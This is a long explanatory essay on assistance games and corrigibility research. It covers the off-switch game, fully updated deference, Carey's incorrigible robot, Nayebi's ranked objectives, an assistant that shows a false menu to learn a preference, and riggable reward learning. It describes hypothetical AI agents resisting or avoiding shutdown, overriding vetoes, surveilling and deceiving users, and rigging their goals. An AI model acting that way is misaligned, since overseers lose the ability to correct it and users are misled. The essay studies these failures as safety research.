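One of their results is that nothing is lost if the assistant never defers, as long as the person can tell it everything she has observed or it already knows everything relevant that she does, however it found out. Her veto is valuable to the assistant because of what only she knows. As the assistant learns more about her, it can serve her better, but it also has less reason to leave decisions to her.

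### Two agents and one manager

Agents that would each defer when alone may stop deferring when there are several. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a marketing manager who oversees two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign. An agent can launch its campaign, scrap it, or ask her. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40 to 60 between them, and the payoff is the average of their values, weighted by budget share. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The manager is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$.

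If the other campaign is scrapped, each agent slightly prefers asking, from which it expects 0.49, to launching, from which it expects 0.48. But if the second agent launches without asking, the first expects −0.10 from launching too, −0.18 from asking, and −0.48 from scrapping its campaign. Asking is worse than launching because the manager might stop the first campaign and leave only the second, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons the same way. The only outcome in which neither agent gains by changing its own move is that both launch without asking.

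The agents in this example start very close to the boundary, since either would bypass the manager even when alone if its expected value were above 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for many other ways of combining two payoffs. They also prove that the problem disappears when the payoffs are added together, because the other agent's campaign then contributes the same amount whatever the first agent does. The problem would also disappear if the manager always picked the best option still open to her, because neither agent could then do better by taking the decision away from her. With a fallible manager, an agent's willingness to ask depends partly on what it expects other agents to do, even if its uncertainty about her preferences is unchanged.

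## An agent that avoids shutdown in order to study people first

In the off-switch game, Rob can learn what Alice wants only by proposing an action and waiting for her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that this is an important limitation. They write that a robot with other sources of information might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act. Such a robot's uncertainty about people's preferences would cause it to resist correction so that it could find out more about them.

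Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this worry into a general argument in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. The problem is that an agent stops deferring to people once it has learned all it expects to learn from them. Yudkowsky adds that an agent that can foresee this point may stop deferring long before reaching it.

### The option of staying on to learn

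Yudkowsky imagines an AI with three candidate utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, each with a one-third chance of being the right one. They differ so much that no outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI also believes people have a fair idea of what they want. If $U_i$ is the right function, people left to themselves will pursue some goal $V_i$, and the best outcome they can reach that way, $v_i$, is fairly good under $U_i$.

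The AI comes to favour $U_1$ and starts optimising mostly for that. Then it sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, and it concludes that $U_1$ must be wrong. That leaves $U_2$ and $U_3$ with a 50% chance each, and the AI seems to have five policies to choose from:

1. Keep optimising $U_1$.
2. Switch to $U_2$.
3. Switch to $U_3$.
4. Optimise the average of $U_2$ and $U_3$.
5. Shut down and let people pursue whatever goal they have.

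The evidence has ruled out $U_1$, and switching to either of the others can't beat optimising their average, which by definition does best on the AI's current beliefs. Call the outcome of optimising the average $u_\Delta$. The AI prefers to shut down whenever

$$0.5\,U_2(u_\Delta) + 0.5\,U_3(u_\Delta) \;<\; 0.5\,U_2(v_2) + 0.5\,U_3(v_3).$$

Suppose the AI would achieve 100 by optimising the right function and 0 by optimising the wrong one, and that it gains nothing by splitting its effort between them. The left side is then 50. If people would achieve 70 in either case, the AI shuts down, even though it is the better optimiser. With a hundred equally likely candidates instead of two, the left side would be 1, and the AI would shut down even if people would achieve only slightly more than that.

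This doesn't work for every set of candidates. Yudkowsky notes that if $U_2$ counts paperclips and $U_3$ counts staples, filling half the universe with each scores higher on average than anything people would plausibly do. So the AI defers only if what people would do scores reasonably well on the functions it is considering.

But the AI also has a sixth policy, which is to avoid being shut down, gather as much evidence as possible about which function is right, and then optimise for the function the evidence favours. If it expects to identify the right function with probability $q$, this policy is worth $100q$ in the example, which is more than 70 once $q$ is above 0.7. People had an advantage only because they knew something that the AI can learn.

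The sixth policy does not specify how the AI gathers its evidence. The people it studies would have just tried to switch it off and may be unwilling to answer questions, so it might have to watch them, go through their records or experiment on them. Sometimes, though, a single question is enough. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It asks people what their favourite colour is, learns that it's red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The colour was all the AI wanted to know about people, and asking about it was not intrusive. The harm came from the goal it was already sure of, which was to fill the universe with paperclips.

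The problem can appear before the AI finishes learning. If the AI can predict that it will eventually want to run things without human interference, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now. It might do so without touching the off switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that an agent may hide information that would prompt people to change its goals, or pretend during training to behave as they wish so that they leave its goals alone.

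### Why it doesn't help to make the agent unable to learn

A designer might try to remove the sixth policy by building an AI that believes it can never find out whether $U_2$ or $U_3$ is right. But the AI was willing to shut down only because it expected people to act differently depending on which was right, and if they would, it can find out by watching them.

Suppose instead that people would do the same thing in both cases, so the AI learns nothing by watching them. It could then leave matters to them only if what they would do is fairly good by both functions. But if such outcomes exist, an AI more capable than people can probably find a better one, so it no longer has a reason to shut down.

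The AI's uncertainty might also have nothing to do with human behaviour. In that case people know nothing useful to it, so it doesn't defer to them. Once it decides it has learned all it can, it acts on the average of its candidate functions, as Rob did when it booked the hotel with no way to learn about Alice.

All three attempts fail because deferring and learning both depend on people's actions reflecting what they want. A designer can't remove this link from the AI's beliefs and still expect it to defer. The designer can instead limit the AI's access to evidence. An AI that can learn about people only through their vetoes is in the original off-switch game, where deferring is its best source of information. Maintaining that limit is an ordinary security problem, since an AI that values information also has a reason to look for new channels.

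### What a second source is worth to Rob

The hotel example can show how large the incentive to get around the switch might be, but its figures are illustrative and depend on the assumed range of values.

In the hotel example, Alice values the hotel somewhere between −40 and 60. If she never makes mistakes, deferring to her is worth 18, as much as knowing her exact value. Disabling the switch to study her therefore gains nothing, and is worse than deferring if it takes any effort.

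Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. There are four cases:

| Alice's answer | Would like the hotel | Would dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 54% | 4% |
| Refuses | 6% | 36% |

Deferring is then worth $0.54 \times 30 - 0.04 \times 20 = 15.4$, so a second source is worth up to 2.6 to Rob.

Only 1.8 of the 2.6 gives Rob a reason to get around the switch. That part comes from hotels that Alice refuses by mistake, and to gain it Rob has to book a hotel after she has said no. The other 0.8 comes from hotels that she approves by mistake. If Rob learned that she would dislike one of these, it could choose not to book it, and her veto would be as effective as before.

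After Alice refuses, there is only a one-in-seven chance that she would like the hotel, and booking it without learning more would be worth about −12.9 on average. If Rob could first find out for certain whether she would like it, staying on after the refusal would be worth about 4.3. In this example, overriding Alice is worthwhile only if Rob also studies her, which is the combination that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned about.

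Rob could also ask Alice whether she is sure. If she is always right on a second look, her answer is worth the full 2.6 to Rob, who needs no other source. If her second answer is as unreliable as her first, and its errors are independent, it is worth only 0.9, and Rob still has some reason to seek information elsewhere.

Rob can also learn too little from a veto, even one that is always correct. Suppose Alice can stay in only one of two hotels, whose values are independent and each between −40 and 60.

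| What Rob does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Proposes one hotel and shuts down if she refuses | 18 |
| Proposes the second hotel after a refusal | 25.2 |
| Books the better hotel, or neither, knowing both values | 28.8 |

Alice has a 40% chance of refusing the first hotel. Being able to propose another is then worth 18, which adds 7.2 to the expected value. Knowing both values adds a further 3.6, because Alice may approve the first hotel when she would have preferred the second.

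The 7.2 comes from staying on, and the 3.6 comes from knowing more in advance. In the original game, Alice can refuse a proposal only by switching Rob off. If she could reject the first hotel without switching Rob off, proposing the second would be ordinary helpfulness. If she does want Rob to stop, Rob loses the 18 it expected from the second proposal.

That loss is smaller if Alice can look after herself. If booking a hotel on her own takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2, she will book the second hotel whenever she values it above 2. Being able to do so is worth about 16.8 to her on average, so Rob gains only about 1.2 for her by staying on. $v_i$ plays this role in Yudkowsky's inequality. An agent loses less by shutting down when it adds less to what people would achieve without it, and a far more capable agent would lose a great deal.

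Here too, Rob doesn't need to study Alice or resist being switched off if he can get a reliable answer to the right question. If he asks at the start which hotel she would like, if either, she names the best option and the expected value is 28.8. The incentive returns when she won't answer, when she doesn't know what she wants, or when there are too many options to ask about.

### Asking permission to observe

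Yudkowsky and Russell had a short exchange in response to Alexander's post. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley works on assistance games. He objected that the sixth policy is itself an action. While the AI gathers evidence, it may be using scarce resources or, in his example, blocking train tracks. Unless it is certain that people would allow this, it does best to tell them what it intends and let them switch it off. He sees no problem with observation that is guaranteed to be harmless.

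This is the best argument that preference uncertainty discourages intrusion. The result about deferring applies to watching people as well as to booking hotels, which is why Rob gained by asking permission before reading anyone's mail. But the argument holds only if Rob's candidate functions include the dislike of being watched, and if asking has little downside.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop exploring while still quite uncertain, once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of looking. On this view, the AI would then have no reason to seek anyone's permission, and because it can foresee reaching that point, it will act to defend itself now.

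This doesn't contradict the theorem that a rational person's veto can never do harm, because the theorem assumes that she decides by the same utility function that the agent is trying to maximise. Suppose all of Rob's candidate functions leave out something that matters to Alice, such as quiet. She refuses several hotels because they are next to nightclubs. Rob can't represent her reason, so it concludes that she often makes mistakes. It then has a reason to overrule her even when she is right. More evidence of the same kind won't correct this, because Rob interprets all of it with the same candidates.

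Alexander thinks the underlying disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky is whether an AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want. Yudkowsky's argument holds if it could, and Russell's reply holds otherwise. Russell thinks the paperclip example works only because the AI in it assigns zero probability to every utility function that people might actually have. He also argues that a small mistake could be tolerable. Suppose the AI never considers the true function, but does consider one whose optimum gives people 99.9% of what they could have had. That is probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

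Russell defines a small mistake here by its results, so the conclusion follows easily. It remains unclear whether a small mistake in the design would lead to a small loss. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people can currently write down will leave the AI with an average utility function far from human values once it has gathered all the evidence worth having.

They also disagreed about how much the approach achieves if the learning rule is imperfect. Russell compared the approach to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a correct algorithm is real progress even without the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves, but he objected that a faulty rule would still produce an AI that people couldn't shut down and fix.

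### Whether a fully informed agent should defer

Some defenders of assistance games accept that an agent will eventually stop deferring, and don't see this as a fault. They argue that if the agent's starting beliefs gave some probability to what people really want, and it has learned correctly, it will refuse to shut down only when shutting down would be bad for them. More capable agents should be wrong about this less often. These defenders therefore see fully updated deference as the familiar problems of choosing the right starting beliefs and keeping an agent's beliefs accurate while it competes with less careful agents.

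This is a good reply to the claim that deference should last forever, but it gives up one of the main reasons for wanting deference. Many researchers want an agent to accept correction because they expect to get its starting beliefs wrong. The agent judges its mistakes partly by those beliefs, so becoming more capable won't necessarily reveal the error. Preference uncertainty could still be useful for a while, because if an agent still has much to learn, people may have time to improve its model of them before it stops deferring.

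How long the agent would study people depends on how patient it is. One that expects to act for a billion years gives up only a millionth of that time by spending a thousand years learning. It would accept that delay to learn a single fact if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that the fact would double the value of everything it did afterwards. Patience makes the agent less likely to act on a wrong guess, but that doesn't make the studying acceptable to the people being studied, and the agent could gain from continuing it for a very long time.

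An agent that knows exactly what people want might still have reasons to listen to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that people may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't, and may see that its plan would be disastrous. *The Veto Variable* adds that an agent certain of its goal may still expect people to catch errors in how it pursues that goal. If it expects nothing useful from their oversight, it gains by making them less likely to use their veto, perhaps by influencing them or becoming indispensable. Both are easier if the agent knows a lot about these people, so it would have a reason to study them even after learning their preferences.

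### A robot with a sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can remove an uncertain agent's reason to obey. In the paper's first game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The parameter $\theta$, which only the person knows, is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function has a sign error, in which case the robot computes $2 + 52\theta$ and values the risky action at either 2 or 54.

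Both numbers are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those games lowers the expected value by 2.5. The most anyone can gain is 2, so the person does badly on average whatever she does. A shutdown button doesn't help her, because the faulty robot expects to gain more by carrying on than by shutting down.

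The faulty robot is uncertain about $\theta$, but nothing it could learn about $\theta$ would change its choice, so it has no incentive to study the person or defer to her. Wrong starting beliefs can thus remove both incentives. Yudkowsky's AI has a different fault. It still has a use for facts about people, but it uses them for a purpose those people would reject.

Carey then considers a robot programmed to obey shutdown commands. The person recommends the safe action and orders the robot to shut down if it takes the risky one. Her payoff is 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it is faulty, an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid situations in which the shutdown button works, the faulty version will do so, and she will again lose on average.

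Rewarding the robot for shutting down also creates problems. If the reward is large enough, the robot shuts down even when nothing is wrong, and so produces nothing. Engineers could instead follow an earlier proposal called utility indifference and set the reward equal to what the robot, on reaching the button, expected to gain by continuing. Small incentives then determine whether the robot avoids the button. It will avoid the button if, say, the button's parts would be slightly useful elsewhere, but not if it would lose slightly more than it gained by doing so.

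A robot also can't always detect its own errors. Smitha Milli and her colleagues proposed a robot that follows orders for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it keeps following orders indefinitely. Carey imagines a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. A person who always orders the good one seems perfectly predictable, so the robot passes the test, stops following orders, and does the bad one forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later command to shut down.

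Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the robot's beliefs, reward function and list of actions contain errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within assistance games but doesn't supply one.

### Putting deference first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, bases deference on ranked objectives instead of preference uncertainty. There are five, in order of importance:

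1. Defer to the person.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

Widely spaced weights on the objectives enforce the ranking. Suppose Rob scores 10 for deferring and −10 for acting alone, a difference of 20. If everything else can add at most 19 points in favour of acting alone, Rob defers.

This holds whatever Rob believes about Alice's preferences, so the problem of fully updated deference does not arise. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the agent always waits for approval when it can, even if the person makes mistakes or knows less than the agent, the cases in which the original result failed. But deferring doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The proof that people benefit on average also assumes that they switch the agent off whenever they should expect its action to do harm, and that the agent being off is not itself harmful.

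There is a further theorem for games with many rounds, which allows for errors in the objectives the agent has learned and in its planning. An agent in such a game might violate a safety objective now to collect more reward later. To prevent this, the theorem requires every safety margin to exceed

$$\frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one round ahead, and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the largest amounts each objective can contribute in a round. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is smaller than that objective's own weight. Since the three objectives above it have larger weights, $B_{\max}$ is more than four times as large. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9.

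So the guarantee covers only agents that care very little about the future. Yudkowsky's argument is about agents that accept a delay to learn more, and the agent that would spend a thousand years studying people has a $\gamma$ very close to 1. Ranking deference first may still work for patient agents, but this theorem doesn't show that it does.

An agent that ranks deference first also has a reason to learn about people. The task is at the bottom of Rob's list, but he still does it better if he knows what Alice wants, and none of the objectives above it concerns privacy. Whether deference protects her privacy depends on how the designer models observation. If reading Alice's mail counts as an action, Rob has to propose it and she can refuse. In Nayebi's game, however, the agent receives its observations before it chooses an action. If those observations include Alice's mail, Rob can read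 all of it and still defer to her perfectly.

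## A scheduling assistant that misstates the options to learn a preference

Besides reading Alice's mail, an assistant can learn about her by changing what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that shows its user a false list of options because her choice from the true list would not reveal what it needs to know. The assistant shares her goals completely and lies to her to serve her better. The example comes from people who favour assistance games, including Russell, who co-wrote the paper.

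### A game in which the assistant can change what the person sees

Their model is the partially observable assistance game. Unlike in an ordinary assistance game, each player sees only part of the situation, as in the file-deletion game, and the assistant's actions can affect what the human sees.

Observation interference is an action that leaves the human with less information than another action that has the same effect on the world and brings the same immediate reward. Emmons and colleagues require the same effect and reward because an assistant sometimes has to choose between informing someone and getting her job done, and they don't want to count every such choice as interference. One observation is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other by deleting or scrambling parts, but couldn't produce the other from it. For example, a thermometer that shows only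 "above freezing" is less informative than one that shows 3 degrees.

Under the other definition, the human acts naively if she picks the option with the best immediate reward whenever her choice doesn't affect what happens next in the world. She won't take a worse option just to tell the assistant something. Most people presumably choose from a menu this way.

### The false menu

Suppose Alice runs jobs on a cluster of computers, called nodes, and two nodes are free. Each node uses either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs come from Intel or AMD. Alice cares a lot about whether she gets a GPU or a CPU node, and slightly about Intel versus AMD. Her assistant, Rob, knows neither preference. Alice will choose a node herself for today's job, and Rob will see which one she picks. Later, Rob will have to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her.

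If the two free nodes are of different kinds, Rob learns what it needs to know from Alice's pick. If both are CPU nodes, she picks her favourite brand, and Rob learns nothing about GPUs. But Rob can alter the listing so that one of the CPU nodes appears to be a GPU node. Alice then picks according to her stronger preference without knowing that she is revealing it, and Rob gets the later job right.

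Emmons and colleagues give the right node a value of 1 today and 10 later. Suppose also that both free nodes have CPUs and that Rob thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer either kind. Rob may be able to ask her which kind she prefers, at a cost of $c$.

| What Rob does | Today's job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the true menu | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Shows the false menu | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
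| Shows the true menu and asks | $1-c$ | 10 | $11-c$ |

The false menu lowers the value of today's choice by 0.5 because it hides which node is Intel and which is AMD, so Alice gets her favourite brand only half the time. It raises the value of the later choice from 5 to 10. If Rob has no way to ask, it gains 4.5 overall by lying.

An honest question is better than the false menu if asking it reduces value by less than 0.5. If the reduction is between 0.5 and 5, asking is still better than learning nothing but worse than the false menu. Rob could also wait for a day when the cluster really offers one node of each kind. Waiting loses an average of 5 for every job Rob schedules in the meantime, so it is worthwhile only if no such job comes up.

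Rob lies only because it is uncertain which kind of node Alice prefers. If it were certain, the false menu would lose 0.5 and gain nothing. But a little uncertainty is enough to make the lie worthwhile. If Rob is 90% sure that she prefers GPUs, it would get the later job wrong 10% of the time without the lie, so learning her preference is worth 1, more than the 0.5 lost. Rob stops lying only when it is more than 95% sure.

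Rob can learn Alice's preference even if she knows his policy and knows that a menu with one GPU node and one CPU node is equally likely to be true or false, because she still picks by the label. If she prefers GPUs, the node labelled as a GPU node is worth 1 to her when the menu is true and 0.5 on average when it is false, or 0.75 overall. The other node is worth less overall, because it is also worth 0.5 on average when the menu is false but is a kind she likes less when the menu is true.

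Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can allow for it. She is then less certain about the nodes but has no false beliefs about them. A user who has never heard of the policy would be misled. In either case Rob is experimenting on her, which is intrusive unless she has agreed to it.

### When honesty costs the assistant nothing

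Proposition 5.2 states that there is a partially observable assistance game in which no optimal pair of strategies combines a naive human with an assistant that doesn't interfere, but some optimal pair combines a naive human with an assistant that does. This holds even if the assistant has no private information and can send the human any message it likes. Rob's ability to explain things to Alice doesn't help because she has no way to answer.

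In the other optimal pairs, Rob is honest and Alice doesn't act naively. If she is offered two CPU nodes, she might take the first if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, ignoring the brands. Rob then infers her preference from her choice. In effect, she imagines the false menu and picks the node she would have picked from it. Emmons and colleagues use the same idea to prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere, as long as the human plays her best response.

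So when Alice plays optimally, Rob no longer has a reason to lie. But in this example honesty does only as well as lying. The total is again 10.5, because Alice uses her choice to send a message and so still gets her less favoured brand half the time.

Emmons and colleagues think people are unlikely to behave like this. Alice and Rob would have to agree on the code beforehand, and Alice would have to follow it against her immediate preference.

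In some games, people can signal their goals without any prior agreement. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only best move for the first shape, but for the second shape, placing one on top is equally good. A person who thinks only about the task can't always get the first shape built. If the robot starts out thinking there is a 30% chance she wants that shape, seeing her place a block at the side raises its estimate only to 46%, so it builds the second. If she chooses her move to inform the robot, and the robot interprets it that way, it can tell from one block which shape she wants.

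This works because a block at the side already slightly favours the first shape, and both players can reason from that. Alice's choice between Intel and AMD doesn't favour either answer about GPUs, so she and Rob have no starting point for the same reasoning.

Finding the best joint strategy can also be very hard. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, no efficient algorithm for repeated assistance games can guarantee more than $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of what the best joint strategy would achieve. The proof assumes that two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are different, as nearly all computer scientists believe. This is a worst-case result, and Alice's problem is small enough to solve by hand, but we still shouldn't assume that people and their assistants will generally find optimal strategies.

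The simpler remedy is to let Alice answer questions. By Theorem 5.3, if both players can send each other unlimited free messages, every game has an optimal pair of strategies in which the human naively takes what she sees at face value and the assistant doesn't interfere. In the example, asking a free question gives a total of 11, so showing the false menu is now strictly worse.

Emmons and colleagues doubt that real channels are this good. They point out that messages from the assistant take the human time and effort, and that the two will sometimes fail to understand each other. They accept that Rob can reasonably just ask when there is one decision to make, but say that asking every time would be cumbersome when there are many.

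That answer is not fully convincing. The human's preferences don't change in their model, so Rob would need to ask about GPUs only once. Asking becomes a burden if Rob has many preferences to learn, but then it would also need many false menus. For each preference, it would still be weighing the drawbacks of asking against the drawbacks of lying.

The worry about misunderstanding is more serious. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and Rob relies on it for $n$ later jobs, whereas her choices from a menu are always reliable. Asking is then better than lying only if

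$$c + 10n\varepsilon < 0.5.$$

With one later job, asking her is worse than showing the false menu if her answers are wrong more than 5% of the time, even if asking carries no penalty. With ten later jobs, the limit is 0.5%. In the off-switch game, doubt about what Alice says also gave Rob a reason to learn about her in other ways.

### If being deceived counts as a loss

The model's reward has no term for being deceived, so the false menu's only harm is that today's job runs on a slightly less suitable processor. Most people would also object to the lie itself, so suppose it lowers Alice's reward by $d$. The false menu is then worth $10.5-d$, which is worse than the true menu if $d$ is above 4.5 and worse than asking if $d$ is above $c-0.5$. For example, if asking lowers the reward by 2 ($c=2$), Rob will ask if $d$ is above 1.5.

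With this term added, the false menu also no longer meets the formal definition of observation interference, because the honest menu doesn't bring the same immediate reward. Proposition 5.2 would then not apply to the false menu. But if $d$ were small, Rob would behave as before.

How well the term protects Alice depends on whether she can answer questions. With $n$ later jobs, showing the false menu gains $5n - 0.5 - d$ compared with learning nothing. If $d$ is 40 and Rob can't ask, it will lie once it has nine later jobs to schedule. If Rob can ask and her answers are reliable, asking is better than lying whenever a question costs less than 40.5. This holds however many later jobs there are, because learning her preference is worth $5n$ either way. If the question costs less than 40.5 but more than $5n$, Rob will neither ask nor lie.

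Rob also has to estimate $d$, and if it can't learn how much Alice minds, it will act on an average, as it did with people's mail. Some evidence suggests that people do mind. OkCupid's *We Experiment On Human Beings!* describes how the dating site told well-matched users that they were bad for each other, presented bad matches as good ones, and watched what happened. Fortune's *OkCupid we experiment on users too* (2014) objected that the site had in effect lied to its users after promising them the most compatible matches. OkCupid was testing its matching algorithm, not learning one user's tastes in order to serve her, and a magazine's objection doesn't measure how much the users minded. But Fortune objected to the lie and the broken promise, and the model includes no penalty for either.

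Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that honesty should constrain what a system may do rather than be weighed against other goals. They expect a system that optimises outcomes to learn that some lies help people, such as inflating confidence in a treatment, which makes patients more likely to stick to it. They would let the system choose its framing and emphasis, but not assert anything it represents as false. Nayebi's ranking, which puts telling the truth above the task, is based on a similar idea.

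Under an honesty constraint, Rob can't show the false menu no matter how much doing so would gain, so it doesn't need to know how much Alice minds being deceived. It asks her for her preference if asking lowers her payoff by less than 5, and otherwise acts on its best guess. If it can't ask, the constraint lowers her payoff by 4.5 with one later job and by more with each additional one. By the model's measure, Alice would sometimes be worse off with an honest assistant. That loss is reasonable here because the measure leaves out part of what she cares about.

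### How common the incentive might be

Proposition 5.2 is an existence proof, which is enough to refute a general guarantee. *AssistanceZero* says that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward and not on human feedback. This removes the incentive to deceive people for their approval, but Rob still has an incentive to mislead Alice because doing so helps it earn more of the true reward.

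*AssistanceZero* also trains its assistant to respond as well as possible to a fixed model of human behaviour. That kind of training can create an incentive to show a false menu, because the modelled person won't adopt a new code to help the assistant.

The proof doesn't show how often such situations arise. Emmons and colleagues say most of their work characterises when interference could happen. They simulated an assistant that hides some products from a shopper, but these simulations test the paper's two other motives for interference, which are conveying the assistant's private information and compensating for human error. They leave experiments on learning preferences to future work.

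The false menu is ahead of the true one by 4.5, so moderate changes to the example's numbers would leave it ahead. But the example also requires that Rob can alter what Alice sees and that her choices from true menus don't already reveal her preference. Lying must also have smaller drawbacks than asking, even counting whatever Alice loses by being deceived. On a real cluster this last condition would usually fail, since Alice could tick a box marked "GPU" in a second or two. It is more likely to hold when people can't describe what they want, or when their choices are much better evidence than their answers.

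Economists and computer scientists have found a related problem in recommendation systems. Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, considers a well-meaning site whose users each choose whatever looks best at the moment. Suppose a familiar restaurant is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8, and a new one is worth 5 on average. The first diner tries the familiar restaurant, so the site learns its value. If the site shares that value, the next diner tries the new restaurant only when the familiar one is worth 4, which is half the time.

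If the site gives her only a recommendation, it can get her to try the new restaurant in almost two thirds of cases. It recommends the new one whenever the familiar one is worth 4, and also in just under a third of the cases where the familiar one is worth 8. She has reason to follow the advice, because the familiar restaurant is worth slightly less than 5 on average when the site recommends the new one. Later diners benefit from what the site learns. If the site always revealed everything, in some cases nobody would ever try the new restaurant, even though it was better.

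Slivkins's result shows that the conflict in Alice's case can arise under quite different assumptions. People who choose what is best for them now may not reveal what a helpful agent needs to know for later decisions, and the agent can learn more by controlling what they see. The result is not evidence that agents with preference uncertainty will often deceive people, because this site withholds information without stating anything false, its users know its policy, and it is learning about restaurants rather than any one diner's tastes.

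## An agent that chooses whom to ask and so steers the answer

When Rob showed Alice a false menu, the lie gave Rob an accurate picture of what she wanted. An agent can also manipulate people into giving a convenient answer, whether or not it is accurate. The two may look alike to Alice, but only the false menu comes from the value of information, because an agent that steers the answer can gain without learning anything.

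*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that pursue an objective while still learning what it is. Its main example is a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. The child can get a reward of 10 if the goal is to be a banker and 1 if the goal is to be a doctor. Either parent would give a definite answer, and that answer would settle the goal. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother, and so in effect chooses its own goal.

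### Learning processes that an agent can rig

In this framework, a learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function $R$, given the complete history $h$ of the agent's actions and observations. Write $\bar{R}_h = \sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$ for the average reward function after history $h$. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi)\,\bar{R}_h$$

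is the same for every policy $\pi$ the agent could follow. The agent's choices may then affect which goal it ends up with, but they can't shift the average. The child's process fails this test, because asking the mother gives the banker's reward function and asking the father gives the doctor's.

A stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. This means that the environment $\mu$ fixes the goal, or at least its probabilities, and that the history matters only as evidence about $\mu$:

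$$P(R\mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

If the parents always agree, the child's process meets this condition, because asking either one reveals what both think. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but the child can still influence it. The average is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents would disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the goal.

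A chess example shows why the difference matters. An agent is supposed to win a game, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can reverse its reward so that it is rewarded for losing. "White wins" and "black wins" are equally likely goals whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

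With a riggable process, an agent may even choose an action that is sure to lower its score on every goal it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because it then scores 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that such an action is never optimal for an agent with an unriggable process.

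They also trained simple agents on a small grid, with money in one direction, a stethoscope in another and a parent on each side. Each move took 0.1 off the score. For comparison, they trained agents whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the comparison agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The ordinary agent first walked over to hear an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent asked neither. Because it hadn't asked, its goal stayed half banker and half doctor, so it took the money and scored 4.9 by its own count but −0.1 by the correct goal.

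A riggable process can therefore lead an agent to ask pointless questions or avoid useful ones, so how much it asks need not reflect how much it has left to learn.

### Why a fixed fact is harder to steer

Suppose, for illustration, that Rob is booking a birthday trip for Alice's mother and can ask either Alice or her brother Ben where it should be. If the seaside is the right choice, booking it is worth 10. If the mountains are the right choice, booking them is worth 6. Booking the wrong trip is worth 0. Rob knows that Alice will say "seaside" and Ben will say "mountains".

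If whoever Rob asks gets to decide, Rob asks Alice. It already knew her answer, so it learns nothing, but it gets 10 instead of 6. It would accept a loss of almost 4 to reach her instead of Ben.

Now suppose the goal is to do whatever their mother wants, which neither answer can change. If Rob already knows what both will say, it has taken their opinions into account and has no reason to ask. So suppose instead that it can't predict their answers, and thinks their mother is equally likely to prefer either trip, and that Alice is right 70% of the time and Ben 90%. Booking the seaside at once is worth 5. Asking Alice first raises this to 5.6, and asking Ben first raises it to 7.2. Rob asks Ben because Ben is more accurate.

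Rob would still be better off if the right answer were "seaside", but it can't expect to move its own beliefs in that direction. For any fixed fact $\theta$ and any question with possible answers $e$,

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(\theta\mid e) = \sum_e P(\theta, e) = P(\theta).$$

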